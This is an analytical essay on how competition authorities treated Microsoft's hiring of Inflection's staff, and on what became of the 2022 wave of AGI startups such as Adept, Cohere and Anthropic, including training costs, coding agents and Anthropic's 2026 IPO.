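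Investors were to receive $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar they had put in and keep their shares, whereas Adept's backers only got their money back. These payouts are hard to reconcile with what Microsoft reportedly paid. Even at the lower rate, repaying all $1.525 billion would have taken about $1.68 billion, roughly $1 billion more than Microsoft's payment. Inflection would add its own cash, according to the article, but VentureBeat wrote that the company had already spent a good part of its funding on Pi. Perhaps some of the 2023 investment had come as computing credit, or some investors took less in cash.

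Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright would have brought no real benefit, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi's users or brand. It said it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported its stated reasons "to an extent", but that some showed additional motives, which the published decision leaves out.

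Critics suspected that Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid merger review. Robison's (2024) *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* called the deal the "most important non-acquisition in AI" and discussed the antitrust questions it raised. Section asked whether Microsoft had cannibalised a company in which it was a lead investor. Hoffman's position was also awkward because he sat on both companies' boards.

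Microsoft's explanation and the critics' suspicion can both be right, because a company that wants only the staff still gains the legal advantage Amazon had with Adept.

### Why a hiring could be a merger

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. It defines an enterprise as all or part of a business's activities, so the buyer doesn't have to acquire a company. The Supreme Court has distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", such as equipment or workers that a firm could have found separately on the open market.

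Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. It said that each employee had chosen to resign and accept an offer, that no offer depended on anyone else accepting, and that Inflection still owned Pi and its technology.

The CMA found that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting the same skills one person at a time, because the team arrived with shared knowledge, established projects and working habits, and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. The CMA considered the team alone enough to count as an enterprise, and the licence strengthened the case. The waiver also weakened Microsoft's account of the hiring as separate individual decisions, because Microsoft and Inflection had to sign it before any job offers could go out.

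The deal also had to reach a minimum size. Inflection's British turnover was too low, so the CMA used the alternative test, under which the merging businesses must together supply at least 25% of some product or service. The CMA counted ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because it considered that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since investing in 2019. Copilot and Pi each had less than 5% of visits, so without ChatGPT they would have fallen far short of 25% on that measure.

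The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, after an inquiry it had opened on 16 July. It concluded that customers would not lose a meaningful competitor. Few of Microsoft's documents mentioned Inflection, and several rival firms knew too little about Pi to assess it.

This is persuasive about Inflection as it stood in early 2024, but less certain for the longer term, because none of the outside firms gave evidence on whether Pi could have become stronger. The CMA relied on the company's flat growth and how difficult its plans would be to carry out.

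The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger but never ruled on its effects. Seven member states had asked it to investigate. In September 2024 the EU's highest court held, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that the Commission could not accept such requests from countries that lacked the power to review a deal themselves. The seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the matter. That November, Germany's competition authority likewise concluded that the hiring could count as a merger, but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for a review.

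The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had arranged its deal with Inflection to avoid notifying the agency. The inquiry does not seem to have led to a public case.

### Inflection under Sean White

Sean White, who had a background in user experience and augmented reality, took over as Inflection's chief executive on the day of the Microsoft announcement. He turned the company towards business customers and cut back Pi. In May 2024 Inflection said it would withdraw the chatbot from WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, according to Neowin's *Inflection pivots from personal chatbot after Microsoft nabs founders*. In August it announced a limit on free messages. In Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024), White said that some people sent many messages a minute for hours at a time, and that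 the company could use far fewer chips without affecting most users. Inflection also let people export their conversations.

That autumn it released Inflection 3.0 and a product called Inflection for Enterprise. Maginative's *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering with New Inflection 3.0 Models* explains that Inflection wanted companies to own an AI system fitted to their data and policies. The automation firm UiPath was a partner. The emotional style that Inflection had developed for Pi became a selling point for business software. Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) describes a shift toward practical business uses, with less interest in "chasing superintelligence".

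In July 2026, Inflection AI (2026) turned at least partly away from business, returning to the language of personal intelligence and announcing Inflection AI Labs, a programme for research and public experiments. The first experiment, Pi Journeys, is meant to help people through changes such as becoming a parent or caring for a relative. Pi also received better voice and memory, reminders, to-do lists and shopping tools, which gave it some of the assistant functions that Suleyman had wanted in 2023.

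White was still chief executive, and Hoffman endorsed the launch. The announcement gives no user numbers or revenue, so it is hard to tell whether Pi has recovered. It describes a system running across "custom fine-tuned models" and mentions no new foundation model. This is a much less ambitious technical plan than building the 22,000-chip cluster.

### Suleyman at Microsoft

Suleyman first took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI products, including Copilot and the Bing search engine. In October 2025 a revised contract with OpenAI allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, and the next month Suleyman announced a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their partnership again in April 2026. Dellinger (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Insists He’s Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*, described Microsoft as wanting to prove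 that it could reach superintelligence on its own.

By August 2026, Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, was leading the superintelligence team. He told Foley (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026) that the long-term mission was self-sufficiency, and discussed tuning Microsoft's models for particular industries.

On 15 October Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a foundation model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its mixture-of-experts design uses only 80 billion of them, about 3%, for each piece of text. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a quarter of the training computation, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider. Microsoft ran the comparison privately, using technical information about OpenAI's models. The comparison covered only the first stage of training, so it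 does not show which company has the better finished product.

Microsoft AI presented seven more models in November in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). Suleyman was still its chief executive in December, when *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he expected models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest.

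## What did the wave of new AGI companies show?

Adept and Inflection were part of a larger movement of researchers leaving the big AI labs. In October 2022, Hogarth and Benaich reported that all but one of the eight Transformer authors had left Google for startups working on AGI, conversational agents, biotech and blockchain. Former DeepMind and OpenAI employees were starting companies too. Four of the startups had together raised $995 million that year: $580 million for Anthropic, $225 million for Inflection, $125 million for Cohere and $65 million for Adept. Of these, only Inflection and Adept were new, since Cohere dated from 2019 and Anthropic from 2021.

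Some researchers left because the large companies were slow to turn research into new products. Parmar told Kahn that Google organised its AI research to improve products it already had. Google also kept its chatbot LaMDA in-house after publishing a paper on it in 2021, and four of that paper's authors later founded or joined the chatbot startup Character.AI. Google had some reason for caution, since Meta received harsh press coverage in August 2022 when its public chatbot BlenderBot 3 produced misinformation.

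Leaving a large lab also meant losing access to its computers. In their 2022 review of computing partnerships, Hogarth and Benaich gave the most prominence to Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI. They also cited Anthropic's ties to Amazon's cloud business and Adept's ties to Oracle, and expected more such deals. They quoted OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who thought "the most benefits will go to whoever has the biggest computer". Nvidia later invested in Cohere, Inflection and Adept.

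### Could researchers leave and build a rival?

Anthropic showed that a new AGI company could become a large business. Its third-quarter revenue rose to $17 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). The company went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that its market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion that day. The shares then fell back but closed 17% above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

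However, the large technology companies supplied much of the money. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, citing CNBC, reports that Amazon and Google both hold stakes worth more than $100 billion. A group including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in the offering. These investors do not run Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, that the founders will largely keep control through a special class of share.

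Cohere also stayed independent but is much smaller. It sells language models and a workplace assistant to businesses, and its revenue reached $240 million in 2025, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic took in about 70 times that amount in a single quarter of 2026. In September Cohere signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German company that builds small language models for businesses and government agencies. Cohere presents the combined company as a transatlantic supplier of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country's own institutions can control.

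The combined company is reportedly valued at $20 billion, nearly three times Cohere's valuation a year earlier. Its backers include the German retailer Schwarz Group, which planned to provide €500 million, and a consortium with Canadian government support was considering another $3 billion. Cohere seems to have found buyers who care where their supplier is based as well as how good its models are. Selling to them is a reasonable business, but it doesn't make Cohere a rival to the largest labs.

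Other startups followed the same path as Adept and Inflection. In August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its leaders, including Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper who had left Google three years earlier. Amazon made a similar deal that month with Covariant, a robotics startup that former OpenAI researchers had founded well before the 2022 wave.

Covariant's case matters because the company already had a sector focus, with its main business in warehouses. Its model, RFM-1, let robots follow commands given as text or images. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that three co-founders and about a quarter of the staff moved to Amazon. Covariant looked after hundreds of robots, while Amazon had more than 750,000, so a researcher who wanted the model widely used had a good reason to go. Covariant's focus on warehouses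 also made it more useful to Amazon, the largest company in that industry.

Having a Transformer author as a founder, which the 2022 scorecard had stressed, turned out to be a poor guide to which startups would last. Adept began with two such founders, Cohere and Character.AI had one each, and Anthropic had none.

### Did training costs push startups towards the cloud companies?

Startups could afford to train the first large models. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 estimated that the computing cost about $12 million for PaLM, Google's largest language model of 2022, and about $78 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained the same year. Adept's $65 million would have covered five training runs the size of PaLM's but not one the size of GPT-4's. Inflection's $225 million would have paid for almost three GPT-4 runs, and Anthropic's $580 million for seven. These estimates cover only the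 final training run, not salaries, data, failed experiments or the cost of serving users.

Better chips soon made a given amount of computation cheaper. Inflection-2 took about 10²⁵ operations in 2023. If an H100 chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, the run needed

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds,

or about 7 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $4 an hour, that comes to between $14 million and $28 million, less than 2% of the $1.525 billion Inflection raised.

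Inflection's larger expense was having enough chips to keep training better models, rather than any single training run. At roughly $30,000 each, the 22,000 H100s in its planned cluster would have cost about $660 million, not counting buildings and electricity. A company could justify that expense if customers were paying for its models, but Inflection's chatbot was free and Adept had few customers.

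Cohere's case suggests that high costs alone did not force startups to join a cloud company. Cohere raised less than Inflection in 2022 but survived, probably because it sold to businesses and did not try to match the largest models. Costs were decisive for companies that wanted to compete at the frontier and had little revenue.

Anthropic needed the cloud companies even more than the startups that were absorbed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. That equals about 11 years of revenue at the October rate, and Anthropic expects to incur half of it by the end of 2030. But it has sales to help cover these commitments. Mowshowitz calculated that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and had $131 billion on hand. Every ambitious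 lab depended on a few suppliers for computing, but a lab with strong sales could buy it without being absorbed by one of them.

### Can one sector lead to general AI?

Several companies have matched the forecast's idea of a sector better than Adept did, though too late to fulfil it.

| Company | Founded | Sector | Stated goal | Funding | Later development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 2022 | Software development | Safe AGI, by automating coding and AI research | About $465 million by August 2024 | Announced a model that could take in 100 million tokens (pieces of text) at once, August 2024 |
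| Poolside | 2023 | Software development | AGI, starting with software | About $626 million by October 2024 | Released the weights of its Laguna models, 2026 |
| EvolutionaryScale | 2023 | Biology | Models for understanding and designing proteins | $142 million in June 2024 | Team joined the research organisation Biohub, November 2025 |
| Periodic Labs | 2025 | Physical science | AI scientists that learn from real experiments | $300 million in September 2025 | Building automated laboratories at its launch |

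Magic and Poolside match the forecast best, because both named AGI as the goal and software as the route. That route is plausible because a computer can run a program and test whether it works, so a model that writes code can get quick and fairly reliable feedback on millions of attempts. AI systems are also software, so a model that becomes good at programming can help build its successor. No other sector in the table offers both advantages. Chemistry experiments also give clear results, but they take materials, equipment and time.

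Neither company has shown that this route works for a specialist. The State of AI Report's scorecard cites Poolside's release of its Laguna M.1 and S 2.1 models as evidence that American labs were returning to open models. The release suggests that Poolside was still building its own models in 2026, but gives little indication of whether they are becoming general.

EvolutionaryScale fits the forecast's life-science example but not its AGI condition, because it set out to model proteins. Periodic Labs is a less clear case, because a system that could form hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results would need broad reasoning but could still be much better at materials science than at law. Success in one field would not by itself show that a company had found a path to general intelligence.

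### How the general labs took coding

The large labs had already entered the developer-tools market during the forecast window. In June 2022, Microsoft's GitHub began selling Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex model, to the general public for $10 a month. Amazon previewed a competitor the same month. Google was testing a tool with more than 10,000 of its own developers, though its single-line suggestions supplied only 2.6% of their code, according to Hogarth and Benaich.

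Four years later, coding had become a very large business. Rojas (2026) reported in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies held 70% of the market, with one far ahead of the other. They are probably Anthropic and OpenAI, judging by the size of their coding products. The remaining 30% is worth about $10 billion a year, which leaves room for specialists. But a new one now has to compete with companies that can spend far more on their models.

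Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) put Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at more than $2.5 billion in February. It had passed $14 billion by June, according to Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on the competition between Anthropic and OpenAI.

OpenAI was catching up in users. The head of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, announced in August that it had passed 20 million weekly users. Tracking data cited by Huxiu shows that use of Codex grew by 20.8% over the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 5.2% for Claude Code. The 20 million figure may include users of OpenAI's office-work agents, because internal company data reported by CNBC gave about the same number for its coding and office-work agents combined. The figure also doesn't show how many users pay. Anthropic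 still had much higher total run-rate revenue at the end of July, about $65 billion compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI.

Anthropic and OpenAI reversed the order that the 2021 forecast imagined, which was to start in one sector and move to general AI. They started with general models, found that programmers would pay for them, and then built products for programmers. Anthropic has since expanded from Claude Code to Cowork, an agent for other kinds of office work, while OpenAI has merged Codex into ChatGPT.

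But the forecast's underlying idea has more support than the fate of the specialists suggests. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and Huxiu reports that Claude was completing more than 80% of the company's internal code by May. Programming may therefore be a route to more general systems, with the general labs best placed to take it because they started with strong models and their own engineers could test each new tool at work.

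General labs will not necessarily take over every sector in the same way. Coding suits them unusually well because the work is digital and easy to check. Drug discovery and materials science also need laboratories and specialised data, which a better language model does not supply.

### Anthropic as a "third pole"

In the 2021 deck, Hogarth and Benaich also predicted that Anthropic, a new AGI company, would publish work "on the level of GPT, Dota, AlphaGo" and so become "a third pole of AGI research". The first two poles were OpenAI, which built GPT and a system that played the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo. A year later, Hogarth and Benaich graded the forecast "No", with the explanation "Not yet".

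That was the right grade, because Anthropic had published nothing comparable by the deadline. But the forecast was an excellent judgement of which company would matter. Anthropic became the most successful company of the wave, ahead of Adept, which the report had named when it marked its forecast of a new AGI company correct. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded OpenAI's for the first time, at $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion. The forecast was wrong about the timing and partly wrong about the means, since Anthropic owes its position more to its products than to one celebrated publication.

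Hogarth's disclosed investment in Anthropic gave him a financial interest in this forecast, which is a reason to read it with caution. The interest did not lead to a generous grade, however. The State of AI Report was more lenient with a 2022 forecast that more than $100 million would go to "dedicated AI Alignment organisations". Its list of its best calls cites Anthropic's $450 million funding round of May 2023 as evidence. Anthropic said the money would support safety research, but it was also building and selling large models, so "dedicated" is an overstatement.

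### More competitors, or more spread-out power?

More labs can make it harder for any one of them to slow down. Anthropic is an example, despite its founders' focus on safety. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company would accept outside evaluators even if other labs did not. It would adopt the rest of its proposals for "pacing the frontier", or controlling the speed of AI development, only if the whole industry did. It also expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. With each additional company at the frontier, a slowdown would need one more company to agree.

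Competition officials have instead worried that too few companies will control AI. The CMA began examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, and the FTC ordered companies to provide information about several investments that cloud companies had made in AI labs. The senators who objected to Amazon's deal with Adept also wanted to preserve competition. On this view, a new lab is valuable because it gives customers and researchers an alternative to the largest firms.

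Both concerns can be valid, but a new lab spreads power only while it stays independent. Adept, Inflection and Character.AI lost their leaders to Amazon, Microsoft and Google within about three years of starting. Their most lasting effect on competition may have been to give those three companies more experienced teams.
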